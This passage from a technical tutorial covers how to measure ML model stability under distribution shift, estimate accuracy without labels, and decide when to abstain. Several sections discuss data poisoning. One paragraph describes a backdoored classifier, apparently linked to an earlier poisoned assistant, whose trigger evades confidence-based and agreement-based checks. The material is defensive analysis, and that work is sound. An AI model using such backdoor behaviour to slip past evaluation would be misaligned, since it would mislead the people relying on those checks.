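To use CVaR, a developer has to choose α, the size of the subpopulation. The stability criterion of Blanchet and colleagues starts instead from a limit r on the average loss and measures the least costly change to the data that reaches it. A change can move the input of example i from x̂ᵢ to xᵢ, give the example a new weight wᵢ, or both. The weights start at 1 and must still average 1 afterwards. The cost is the average over all examples of

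θ₁ wᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² + θ₂ (wᵢ ln wᵢ − wᵢ + 1).

The parameter θ₁ sets the penalty for moving examples, which represents changes such as measurement errors. The parameter θ₂ sets the penalty for reweighting them, which represents subpopulation shift. Setting either parameter to infinity rules out that kind of change. The penalty for changing a label is always infinite. Blanchet and colleagues keep 1/θ₁ + 1/θ₂ equal to 5 in their experiments, so lowering one penalty raises the other.

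If only reweighting is possible, the cost is θ₂ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old distributions:

KL = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of case i before and after the change. The divergence is zero when nothing changes.

A test set may have thousands of weights, but the cheapest solution has a simple form. Raising wᵢ slightly costs θ₂ ln wᵢ per unit and adds loss in proportion to ℓᵢ. At the minimum, ln wᵢ must equal λℓᵢ plus a constant that is the same for every example, so

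wᵢ ∝ e^(λℓᵢ).

This is the most damaging distribution, in which weights grow exponentially with the loss. The only unknown is λ, and the dual formula finds it with a search over a single number:

minimum cost = θ₂ × max over λ ≥ 0 of { λr − ln(average of e^(λℓᵢ)) }.

If a shift can move examples as well as reweight them, the worst case moves each one to the point where the extra loss most exceeds the penalty for moving it, and the example's weight grows exponentially with that difference. When the loss counts errors, a correctly classified example moves only if a misclassified point is close enough. A model with many correct answers near its decision boundary therefore fails under a smaller shift than its test accuracy suggests.

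Blanchet and colleagues illustrate this with 200 points in two classes. Reweighting alone put very large weights on a few points near the boundary, and moving the points without reweighting them pushed many a long way. Allowing both produced more moderate changes, which they consider more realistic.

### How the answer depends on the allowed shifts

Take the 98%/60% model again, with 5% rare cases and a limit of 10% error. If only the mix of common and rare cases can change, the rare share q has to satisfy

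0.02(1 − q) + 0.40q = 0.10,

so q is 0.08/0.38, or about 21%. The KL divergence is

0.2105 ln(0.2105/0.05) + 0.7895 ln(0.7895/0.95) = 0.157.

If any example can be reweighted, the search only has to raise the total weight of the errors from 3.9% to 10%:

0.10 ln(0.10/0.039) + 0.90 ln(0.90/0.961) = 0.035.

In this case λ is about 1, and each error gets about 2.7 times the weight of a correct answer. The share of rare cases rises only from 5% to 8%. Most of the increase in error comes from harder cases within each group, which raise the error rate from 2% to 5% on common cases and from 40% to 65% on rare ones.

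These divergences limit how likely a random sample from the original distribution is to look at least as bad as the shifted one. For a sample of n cases, that probability is at most e^(−n × KL). With 100 cases, this upper bound is about 3% for an error rate of 10%, but about one in six million for a rare share of 21%.

The choice of allowed shifts can also reverse the ranking of two models. The second model from the earlier comparison is 97% accurate on common cases and 75% accurate on rare ones:

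| | 98%/60% model | 97%/75% model |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the original data | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| KL divergence to reach 10% error, mix only | 0.157 | 0.363 |
| KL divergence to reach 10% error, any reweighting | 0.035 | 0.032 |

The second model is much more stable if only the mix can change, but slightly less stable if any of the data can be reweighted. When the loss counts errors, stability under free reweighting depends only on the original error rate, so it ranks models in the same order as ordinary accuracy.

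*The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) proposes a closely related measure. Blanchet and colleagues' criterion reduces to it when examples cannot be moved. The s-value is e^(−KL), where KL is the KL divergence of the smallest shift that brings a chosen quantity to zero, such as the gap between a model's error and its limit. Values near 1 mean that a small shift is enough. The general s-value allows any reweighting, while the directional s-value allows changes only in the distribution of chosen variables. For the 98%/60% model, the general s-value is 0.97 and the directional s-value is 0.86. Gupta and Rothenhäusler recommend treating values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, but say the threshold should depend on the size of the expected shift.

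Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with nearly identical regression lines, illustrates how much the general and directional s-values can differ. In one of the datasets, the general s-value of the slope is 0.465. The directional s-value is 0 when only the distribution of the input can change, so no such shift can bring the slope to zero.

A stability threshold is the size of the smallest harmful shift, so larger shifts can still be harmless. If the rare cases disappeared, the KL divergence would be 0.051, which is above the free-reweighting threshold of 0.035, but the model's accuracy would rise to 98%. A developer therefore can't predict failure just by comparing the size of a shift with the threshold.

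### Results on real data

Blanchet and colleagues tested their criterion on three tasks, including predicting whether people in California earned more than $50,000. On that task, small neural networks trained to resist altered inputs were the most stable when the criterion counted altering examples as a small shift, while networks trained to focus on high losses were the most stable when it counted reweighting examples as a small shift. Both were more stable than networks from ordinary training. But a model counted as failing only when its average loss reached 3.0, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 5% and is a far more severe failure than most benign shifts would cause.

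They also used the criterion to find which input features a model depends on too much, by letting the search move only one feature at a time and setting the limit at 40% error.

- **Income.** A logistic regression and a neural network had accuracies within about one percentage point of each other, but the network was more sensitive to its inputs. Both were notably sensitive to the feature that recorded whether a person was American Indian. The network's accuracy dropped from 82% to 72% for the racial group on which it did worst. Retraining with changes to this one feature improved the worst group's accuracy more than retraining with changes to all the racial features.
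- **Public health insurance.** The task was to predict which low-income Californians had public insurance. The network was more accurate than the logistic regression (71% against 67%) and less sensitive to its inputs, so the simpler model is not always the more stable one. The American Indian feature again stood out.
- **COVID-19 mortality.** Using records of 6,882 patients in Brazil, both models depended heavily on age. The logistic regression was accurate for patients under 40 and for those aged 70 or over, but had low F1 scores in both groups. It tended to predict that young patients would survive and old patients would die, whatever their symptoms. Training a separate model for each age group raised the F1 scores substantially.

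These findings show that the criterion can find real weaknesses, but they come from comparing groups within the same data. In *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) used data from later years to test a version of the criterion that only reweights examples. They trained three models on a 2015 US health survey to predict whether low-income people had recently visited a doctor. The search could change only the distribution of a few core variables, such as employment and health status, and a model counted as failing at 44% error.

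| Model | Test error in 2015 | Stability (KL divergence) | Accuracy in later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 14.9% | 0.64 | Fell substantially |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.71 | Stable |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 | Stable |

The criterion correctly singled out LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, even though LightGBM had the lowest test error. LightGBM relied too much on the number of home visits by health workers, and the distribution of that number changed a lot over time. But the gap between two models' stability values was a poor guide to how differently they performed. LightGBM differed by only 0.07 from the random forest, which held up well, while two models that did about equally well differed by 0.26. With only three models, even the correct ranking could partly be luck.

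The same paper's second test compares rules for deciding which job in a queue to serve next. A neural network had a slightly lower average cost than a simple rule under the conditions the network was trained on, but it also had a lower stability value. The simple rule performed better under five simulated changes, such as a sudden increase in arrivals.

Stability is also hard to estimate when the limit is far above the current average loss, because the estimate then depends on the few largest losses in the test set. Namkoong and colleagues prove that no estimator can avoid this problem. It helps to estimate stability for several limits, including some close to the current average loss, and to repeat each estimate on random resamples of the test data.

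### Whether free reweighting is too pessimistic

The main objection to free reweighting is that it assumes the world changes in the way that hurts the model most. A new hospital differs in many small ways. Some make the model's task harder and others easier, so their effects partly cancel out. Gupta and Rothenhäusler, as well as Namkoong and colleagues, warn that allowing every shift may be too conservative.

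*Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) analyzes 680 psychology studies that tested 25 hypotheses at 65 sites, with each site trying to follow the same procedure as the others. The researchers used the results at one site to predict a range for the result at another. Ranges that allowed for a worst-case shift contained the true result often enough but were too wide to be very useful, even though the researchers had used the data to set the size of the worst case.

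Ranges that allowed only for differences in age, education and other recorded variables were too narrow, because people with the same recorded characteristics also responded differently at different sites. The mix-only threshold in the example above likewise assumes that accuracy stays at 98% on common cases and 60% on rare ones. If the task also becomes harder within each group, the model can reach 10% error well before rare cases make up 21% of the data.

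Jin and colleagues propose a solution between the two. They found that, after suitable standardisation, the unobserved part of the shift was often no larger than the observed part, so the observed part can set a limit on it. Using this limit gave much shorter ranges that were still reliable. They caution that the pattern may hold only where people try to keep conditions the same. It may fail if one study recruits students and the next recruits only middle-aged people. The studies measured psychological effects, so a model's errors may not follow the same pattern.

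A developer can calculate two thresholds, one for changes in a few variables that are likely to shift and one for any reweighting of the data. If the second threshold is well above any plausible shift, no plausible reweighting should make the model fail. If only the first threshold is that high, the model's safety depends on its accuracy within each group staying about the same, which the developer can check with a small labelled sample.

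### Certificates of average accuracy

For neural networks, a search that moves examples may miss the most damaging moves, which makes the computed threshold too high. A certificate avoids this risk because it is a mathematical guarantee that covers every shift up to a given size.

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, measure the size of a shift by the Wasserstein distance, ε. This is the smallest average distance that examples have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one. Some examples can move a long way if others barely move. The method works as follows:

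1. Add random noise to each input before the model sees it. If two inputs are close, their noisy versions have similar distributions, so the model has a similar chance of being right on both.
2. Find a function ψ(d) that limits how much this chance can differ between two inputs at distance d. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, this is ψ(d) = erf(d/(2√2 σ)), where erf is the error function.
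3. Average over all the examples. Because ψ rises ever more slowly as d grows, an average distance of ε can change average accuracy by at most ψ(ε).

The guarantee is

accuracy after the shift ≥ accuracy before the shift − ψ(ε),

where both accuracies are those of the model with noisy inputs.

Kumar and colleagues applied this to colour changes in CIFAR-10 pictures. They measured distance on a scale where doubling the intensity of red counts as 1. Suppose σ = 2 and the model is 90% accurate on noisy inputs. If the red doubles in half the pictures, ε is at most 0.5 and accuracy can fall by at most 9.9 points, to 80.1%. If it doubles in every picture, the guaranteed accuracy is 70.3%. A larger σ adds more noise, which makes ψ smaller but can also lower the accuracy before the shift.

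For some changes, the guarantee stays equally strong however large the shift is. When the noise was a random choice of one colour channel, the certified accuracy was 87.1% for colour shifts of any size. The certificates also take little compute, because each test picture needs only one noisy copy. The calculation took about 25 seconds with 100,000 samples.

The certificates cover only changes with a defined distance. Kumar and colleagues name weather, user preferences and facial expressions as harder cases for future work. The distance is infinite if a label changes, so the guarantee excludes any change in the mix of labels, however small. The certificates also don't guarantee accuracy for individual groups. A model with a guaranteed average accuracy of 80% could be wrong on every example from a group that makes up no more than 20% of the data.

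Another approach needs no noise. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) combines the size of the shift with a certified limit on how quickly the model's loss can change as its input changes. Kumar and colleagues note that such limits tend to be extremely large for deep networks. This can make the guarantee too weak to use. Some certificates must also account for the distance between the test sample and the distribution it came from. According to *Concave Certificates* (2026), this distance shrinks only as N^(−1/n) for N examples with n dimensions, so halving it in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as much data.

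### Errors in the evaluation data

All these methods assume that the labels in the test set are right. A wrong label gives a confident correct answer a very large loss, and a worst-case search is designed to find large losses.

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on each of 1,000 test examples. If ten of the labels are wrong and the loss on those examples is 6.9, the average loss rises only from 0.10 to 0.17. But CVaR at α = 5% rises from 0.1 to

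(10 × 6.9 + 40 × 0.1) / 50 = 1.46.

The effect on the stability criterion is even greater. With correct labels, no reweighting could raise the average loss to 0.5, because every loss is 0.1. With ten wrong labels, a reweighting can reach 0.5 by raising their share of the weight from 1% to 5.9%, a KL divergence of 0.057. The model would look fragile only because of the wrong labels.

Counting errors instead of using the loss reduces the effect of wrong test labels but doesn't remove it. If 1% of the labels in a two-class test set are flipped at random, the measured error of the 98%/60% model rises from 3.9% to 4.8%. The free-reweighting threshold falls from 0.035 to 0.023, and the mix-only threshold falls from 0.157 to 0.123. Worst-group accuracy hardly changes on average, but it can change a lot when the group is small. For example, two wrong labels among 50 rare cases can lower it from 60%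 to 56%. Certificates of average accuracy are the least affected, since mislabeling 1% of the test set changes them by at most one percentage point.

Outliers in the inputs can distort measurements of how far examples move. Developers often divide each feature by its standard deviation so that distances are comparable across features. If a few values from a broken instrument double the standard deviation, every change in that feature looks half as large, and its squared distance is a quarter of what it should be. The shift needed to make the model fail then looks too small, so the model seems more fragile than it is. Dividing by the median distance from the median instead avoids this.

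As in training data, the examples with the highest losses may be real rare cases, so the developer should not simply delete them. Before the developer recalculates the figure, someone who can't see the model's answers should relabel the examples that receive the most weight. This corrects only labelling mistakes that make the model look worse. A wrong label that matches a wrong answer has a low loss, so the developer should also relabel a random sample from each important group to find these mistakes.

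## Estimating accuracy when the new data has no labels

A stability threshold shows how much shift a model could take, but not how accurate the model is on new data. Developers often have thousands of new inputs without labels. Several methods estimate accuracy from these inputs, the model's outputs on them and a labelled validation set from the original distribution.

### Why no method works for every shift

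Suppose the earlier bank model, which has no data on interest rates, predicts that 1,000 new applicants will all repay their loans.

- If interest rates stay low, 950 repay and the model is 95% accurate.
- If interest rates rise, 600 repay and the model is 60% accurate.

The applications are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only the applications and the model's outputs gives the same estimate for both. That estimate must be wrong in at least one case.

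*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be worked out only if assumptions about the shift determine P(Y|X) in the new data. Different assumptions can fit the same unlabeled data and give different accuracies. Suppose a blood test is high in 90% of ill people and 30% of healthy people, and a model diagnoses illness whenever the test is high. Half the people in the original data are ill, so the model is 80% accurate. In the new data, 84% of readings are high. If the test is still high in the same share of ill and healthy people (label shift), 90% of people are now ill and accuracy is 88%. If instead the chance of illness at each reading has stayed the same (covariate shift), accuracy is 77%.

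According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods for estimating accuracy without labels commonly assume that P(Y|X) has not changed. A developer who uses one should have a reason to believe that P(Y|X) is the same in the new data.

### Average confidence and thresholded confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence in its answers on the new inputs. It is right if the model is calibrated on the new data, but without labels a developer can check calibration only on the original data. Developers usually first apply temperature scaling, which divides the model's class scores by a number chosen to improve calibration on the validation set. In Garg and colleagues' tests, this reduced the estimate's average error from 18.1 to 6.0 percentage points on natural shifts from ImageNet, and from 33.5 to 12.8 points on satellite images.

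Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues introduced, replaces the mean with a count:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on the validation set.
2. Find the threshold t for which the share of validation examples with confidence above t equals that accuracy.
3. Estimate the new accuracy as the share of new examples with confidence above t.

Take ten validation examples, of which the model gets eight right, and ten new examples:

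| Data | Confidences |
|---|---|
| Validation | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.85, 0.80, 0.73, 0.71, 0.44 |
| New | 0.98, 0.96, 0.91, 0.86, 0.79, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.58, 0.52 |

Eight validation examples have confidence above the 0.72 threshold. Six of the ten new examples do, so the estimated accuracy is 60%. Average confidence on the new examples gives an estimate of 77%. A third method, difference of confidences, subtracts the fall in average confidence from the validation accuracy, giving 80 − (82.4 − 77.0) = 74.6%. Estimates this far apart are a reason to label some of the new examples.

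The threshold method can tolerate overconfidence if the same threshold suits both datasets. When it used a score based on all the class probabilities instead of only the highest, its average error was 0.8 points on the natural ImageNet shifts and 2.7 on the satellite images. Garg and colleagues prove that the method works in a simple model where a misleading feature becomes more or less closely linked to the label. In the same model, it overestimates accuracy if the strongest values of the useful feature disappear from the new data.

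### Agreement between models

The agreement between two models is the share of inputs on which they give the same answer, so measuring it takes no labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared agreement on original and shifted data for many pairs of neural networks. When the networks' accuracies followed a straight line on the probit scale, as in Miller and colleagues' experiments, so did their agreements, and the two lines nearly coincided. A developer can therefore estimate the accuracy line without labels from the new data:

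1. Measure the agreement of every pair of networks on the validation inputs and on the new inputs.
2. Convert the agreements to probits and fit a line.
3. Check that the points lie close to the line. If they don't, stop.
4. Put the validation accuracy of the model of interest into the equation of the line.

On ImageNetV2, the agreement line had slope 0.972 and intercept −0.274. A model with 80% accuracy on the original data has a probit value of 0.842, so the estimate is

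Φ(0.972 × 0.842 − 0.274) = Φ(0.544) = 70.7%.

The true accuracy line, with slope 0.946 and intercept −0.309, gives 68.7%, so the estimate is two points too high.

A refined version also uses the model's agreement with the others on the new data. Its average error ranged from 0.3 to 3.9 points across eight shifts where the agreements followed a line. Treating raw agreement as the accuracy is much less reliable. On satellite images, its error was 9.0 points, compared with 1.3 for the refined version.

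A low R² in step 3 is a warning that this method's estimates may be inaccurate. R² for the agreement line was only 0.23 on tissue samples from a new hospital and 0.42 on photographs from new wildlife cameras. On these datasets, the refined method was off by about 5 points, compared with about 12 for thresholded confidence. The match between the two lines held only for neural networks, not for other models such as random forests. The developer doesn't need many separate networks, because copies saved during a single training run gave average errors of 2.2 points on a replication of CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

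### A bound from disagreement

An estimate can be accurate on average and still be far too optimistic about one particular shift. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, instead compute an upper limit on the error. For a model h and another classifier h′, they define the disagreement discrepancy as

Δ(h, h′) = (disagreement on new data) − (disagreement on original data).

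If h′ were the true labelling rule, the model's disagreement with h′ would be its error, and Δ would be exactly the increase in error. The true rule is unknown, so the developer trains a critic, a classifier that agrees with the model on the original data and disagrees with it as often as possible on the new data. The critic is a linear function of the model's internal features or class scores.

The method assumes that the true rule has no larger a discrepancy than the critic. With n_S original examples and n_T new ones, the following then holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

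new error ≤ original error + Δ(h, critic) + √((n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)),

where the first two terms on the right are measured on data held out from the critic's training. Suppose the model has 5% error on the original data, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of original inputs and 18% of new ones. With 5,000 examples of each kind and δ = 0.01, the limit is 5 + 15 + 4.8 = 24.8% error, so accuracy should be at least 75.2%.

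The bound is "almost" provable because the statistical step is proved but the assumption is not. Nobody can confirm the assumption without labels, because it is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that the assumption is plausible because the critic is trained to make the model's error look large, while the true labels are not chosen for that purpose.

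In tests on 11 image datasets, the true error stayed within the bound in 98.9% of cases when the critic used class scores. Thresholded confidence overestimated accuracy in 70% of the same cases, and average confidence in 88%. However, the bound was further from the true error, by 15.0 points on average compared with 6.7 for thresholded confidence. The bound held in only 75% of cases for models trained to give the original and new data similar features. This training also removes the differences that the critic needs.

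The critic's training can also miss the largest discrepancy, which makes the bound too low. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen with the original loss when there are more than two classes. That loss compares the score of the model's answer with the average score of all the other classes, but the critic disagrees with the model whenever any one of them scores higher. The paper's replacement loss, −ln(1 − p), where p is the critic's probability for the model's answer, found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 comparisons. With either loss, errors exceeded the bound more often than the guarantee allows when δ was small.

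### Recent comparisons

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. It measured the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies. A correlation of 1 means the method put the models in exactly the right order. Thresholded confidence (0.68) and agreement (0.67) had the highest average correlations, followed by thresholded optimal transport (0.59), which measures how far the model's predictions are from the original mix of labels. Neighbourhood invariance, which checks whether answers stay the same when inputs change slightly, averaged 0.51 on the 27 image datasets. The benchmark did not include plain average confidence or the disagreement bound.

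The averages hide large differences between shifts:

| Shifted data | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Thresholded optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with synthetic corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| New wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 |
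| Chest X-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

A negative correlation means that a developer who picked the model with the best score would tend to pick a bad one. In the last three rows, every test example has the same true label, which violates the optimal-transport method's assumption that the mix of labels changes little.

A good ranking does not guarantee a good estimate. Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, measured the average error of the estimates themselves, in percentage points:

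| Shifted data | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 4.82 | 1.27 | 1.22 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 7.97 | 4.59 | 4.19 |
| ImageNetV2 | 3.63 | 0.75 | 3.22 |
| Amazon reviews by new users | 3.70 | 5.90 | 0.97 |
| Office objects from other image sources | 38.67 | 41.55 | 7.77 |
| Later scientific papers | 9.06 | 25.31 | 1.30 |

CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are replications of CIFAR-10. ALSA is Liu and colleagues' own method. It uses the validation set to learn how often the model is right in different regions of its raw class scores. They trained the CIFAR-10 models on data with classes of unequal size and averaged the results over three runs. The small differences between thresholded confidence and ALSA on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 could easily be due to chance.

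Estimates can rank accuracies well and still be far from the true values. On the scientific papers, one network's thresholded estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with true accuracy from year to year but were wrong by 25 points on average. A developer could have used them to see that accuracy was falling, but not to decide whether it was still acceptable.

Newer methods use outside information. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) uses a large general-purpose model as a second reference, because a model's own confidence and agreement can mislead after a shift. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that changes in the mix of predicted labels affected estimates based on average confidence more than those from an optimal-transport method, whose errors mostly stayed below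 10 points.

### How faults in the training data break the estimates

| Method | Fault that can break it | How the failure would show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Rare groups on which the model is overconfident | High confidence in a group, but low accuracy on a few labels from it | Tested |
| Thresholded confidence | Kinds of case missing from the validation set | A threshold that fits the validation set but not a labelled sample of the new kind | Tested |
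| Agreement | Label errors that all the models have memorised | High agreement on cases that an expert labels differently | Inferred |
| Disagreement bound | Differences between sources that training has removed from the features | More errors in a labelled sample than the bound allows | Tested |
| All four | A trigger that becomes common | A changed answer when someone removes the trigger from the input | Inferred |

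**Rare groups.** Garg and colleagues tested image classifiers on new kinds of object within known classes. Accuracy estimates based on average confidence were wrong by 22 to 30 points, compared with 10 to 16 for shifts among familiar kinds. For thresholded confidence, the error was 7 to 18 points, compared with 4 to 10. Misleading features make the problem worse. Yu and colleagues describe a model that has learned to link blond hair with women and confidently labels blond men as not blond. The methods did not fail this way when they tested single classes of a dataset without such a strong link, so a narrow group of cases is not enough by itself to cause the failure.

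**Shared memorised errors.** Suppose several networks have memorised the same wrong label for a kind of case that makes up 1% of the original data and 15% of the new data. They all give the same wrong answer, so agreement stays high and the fitted line predicts almost no loss, while true accuracy falls by about 14 points. Shared errors that are equally common in both datasets do less harm, because the method relies on how agreement changes. Sanyal and colleagues found that label noise can also reverse the relation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data, a case that Baek and colleagues left for future study. If the agreement line still sloped upwards, the method would rank the models in the wrong order and step 3 would not detect the problem.

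Tests on language models confirm that models can agree on wrong answers, although the tests don't trace these errors to memorised labels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, and that this was more common among accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from two companies gave some of the same wrong answers even with high confidence, though it had only 12 such questions.

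Suppose a classifier is poisoned like the earlier assistant, which fails on 3.6% of inputs when its trigger name appears in 5% of them. If the classifier gives the attacker's answer confidently, both confidence methods count that answer as correct, and other models trained on the same poisoned data will agree with it. The disagreement bound might still hold. If the classifier's features separate inputs containing the name from other inputs, the critic can disagree with the classifier on every input containing the name, which adds 5 percentage points to the bound. The critic can't do this if the backdoor makes those inputs look like ordinary members of the attacker's chosen class.

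**Errors in the validation set.** Every method here starts from labelled original data, so errors in those labels carry over into the accuracy estimate. If a model is 90% accurate and 5% of the validation labels are wrong at random, its measured accuracy is about 86%. Thresholded confidence then sets its threshold too high and gives an estimate about 4 points too low, even without a shift. This too is an inference, drawn directly from the procedure.

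### How many labels to buy

Labeling a small random sample of new examples can reveal the worst failures. Suppose a method estimates 90% accuracy, and the developer labels 100 new examples and rejects the estimate if the model gets 84 or fewer right. This check would reject a correct estimate about 4% of the time. If true accuracy is only 80%, it would reject the estimate about 87% of the time. It would almost always detect an error of 25 points, like the one on scientific papers.

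Smaller errors take many more labels. For an 80% chance of catching an estimate of 90% that is too high, with a 5% risk of rejecting a correct one, the developer needs roughly:

- 70 labels if true accuracy is 80%,
- 250 labels if it is 85%,
- 1,500 labels if it is 88%.

These numbers rely on a normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality, which Rosenfeld and Garg use in their proof, needs no approximation but requires more labels. It takes ln(20) / (2 × 0.05²), or about 600 labels, to guarantee with 95% probability that true accuracy is no more than 5 points below the measured figure.

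The same labels can correct an estimate as well as check it. Suppose 88% of all new examples exceed the confidence threshold. Among 250 labelled examples, 86% exceed it, but the model is right on only 80%. The threshold overstates accuracy by 6 points in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 88 − 6 = 82%. If the sample is random, this estimate is right on average under any shift. It is more precise than the sample accuracy of 80% only if exceeding the threshold is a good predictor of whether the model is right. In a related approach, *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains an accuracy estimator on many models and datasets, then adapts it to a new model with a small labelled set.

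For most projects, about 250 labels on randomly chosen cases are a sensible start. They are enough to detect errors of 5 points or more, while the next 1,250 mainly help detect errors too small to change most decisions. But the sample will contain only about 12 cases from a group that makes up 5% of the data. Further money is better spent on about 70 labels from each group that matters, starting with groups that are rare or missing in the validation set.

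## Deciding when to trust a single prediction

A doctor who knows that a model is about 90% accurate on new data still does not know whether it is right about a particular patient. One option is abstention, where the model gives no answer and a person takes over the case. Other methods attach a guarantee to individual answers or return a set of possible answers. All of these methods leave some cases for the user to resolve.

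### Abstention and its cost

The simplest rule is to answer only when the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. Suppose a model makes ten predictions with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.85, 0.80, 0.73, 0.66 and 0.52, and the predictions at 0.88, 0.66 and 0.52 are wrong.

| Confidence threshold | Share of cases answered | Error rate on answered cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 40% | 0% |
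| 0.86 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.70 | 80% | 12.5% |
| None | 100% | 30% |

Plotting the last column against the middle one gives the risk-coverage curve. A user who can accept a 15% error rate could let this model answer 80% of cases. The curve usually rises as the model answers more cases, but a single confident mistake can interrupt the pattern, as it does here at 0.88.

Good calibration on held-out data does not guarantee a useful curve. One calibrated version of the 98%/60% model gives every answer a confidence of 0.961, so its confidence can't be used to choose which cases to answer. The other gives rare cases a confidence of 0.60, so a threshold of 0.90 removes them all. If rare cases rise from 5% to 15% of the data, this second version answers 85% of cases instead of 95%, but its error rate on the cases it answers stays at 2%.

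Abstention fails when the model is confidently wrong, for example because it has memorised label errors or learned a backdoor. A developer therefore needs labels from the new distribution to check the curve after a shift.

### Reliable learners and the threshold example

*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter test than confidence. The learner keeps every rule in a given class that fits the training data, and answers only where all the kept rules agree. If the true rule is in the class and the data is clean, the learner keeps it, so the shared answer must be right.

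Suppose the true rule is that a patient is ill when a blood reading reaches some unknown threshold. In the training data, five patients with readings from 1 to 5 are healthy and five with readings from 6 to 10 are ill. Any threshold above 5 and up to 6 fits this data, so the learner guarantees its answers for readings up to 5 and from 6 upwards, and abstains in between.

If someone may have altered one label, the true rule could disagree with one recorded label, so the learner has to keep every threshold that makes at most one error. These thresholds range from just above 4 to 7, so the learner abstains between 4 and 7. With two possible alterations, it abstains between 3 and 8. If new readings are spread evenly from 0.5 to 10.5, the share of abstentions rises from 10% with no alterations to 30% with one and 50% with two. With five possible alterations, the learner can't guarantee any prediction,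 because the rules "everyone is ill" and "everyone is healthy" each make five errors.

The wider gap prevents false guarantees. Suppose the true threshold is 5.5 and an attacker changes the label at 5 to "ill". A learner that assumes every label is correct would wrongly guarantee that a patient with a reading of 5.2 is ill. A learner that allows for one altered label abstains on this patient.

The learner can also work out a corruption budget for each answer, which is the number of altered training examples the guarantee can withstand. For each possible label, it finds the fewest training errors that any rule in the class makes while giving the new case that label. The budget is the larger of these two numbers minus one. With the original ten examples, the results are:

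| New reading | Fewest errors if "healthy" | Fewest errors if "ill" | Answer | Corruption budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 4 | Healthy | 3 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 2 | Healthy | 1 |
| 4.5 | 0 | 1 | Healthy | 0 |
| 5.5 | 0 | 0 | Abstain | None |
| 8.5 | 3 | 0 | Ill | 2 |

An attacker who stays within the budget cannot make a guaranteed answer wrong, but can weaken the guarantee. For example, relabelling the patient at 5 as ill lowers the budget at 3.5 from one to zero. If the attacker can alter any single example, only readings of 3 or below and 8 or above are certain to keep a budget of at least one. Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner with the same guarantee can protect a larger region.

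Agreement is harder to reach with more input features. For linear classifiers on data spread uniformly over a ball in d dimensions, the share of abstentions is at most

π√d × (2η + ε),

where η is the altered share of the training data and ε allows for sampling error. With η = 1% and ε = 0.1%, this limit is 20% in nine dimensions and 66% in 100. Above about 230 dimensions it exceeds 100% and says nothing. The assumption about the data also matters. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) proves that, without assumptions about the distribution, learning linear classifiers robustly is impossible when an attacker can alter a constant fraction of the data to target a particular case.

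Neural networks pose a further problem because they can fit the same training data in many ways, and the learner must abstain on any case where two perfect fits disagree. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2024) addresses this by assuming a limit on the complexity of the true rule. In the blood-test example, a rule could fit all ten patients and still label 3.5 as ill, but it would have to switch between healthy and ill three times instead of once. The answer "healthy" is right if the training data is clean and the true rule has fewer than three switches. The user has to decide whether that limit is reasonable, and for a neural network there may be no obvious way to choose one.

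### What the guarantee needs under distribution shift

The reliable learner's guarantee applies to a particular input, so it doesn't depend on how common that input is. Balcan and colleagues (2023) show that the guarantee therefore still holds after a distribution shift, even to inputs that never appeared in training. This requires a single rule in the class to be right on all the data before and after the shift. The guarantee fails under concept shift. For example, if a new laboratory method changes which readings indicate illness, the learner can give a guaranteed answer that is wrong.

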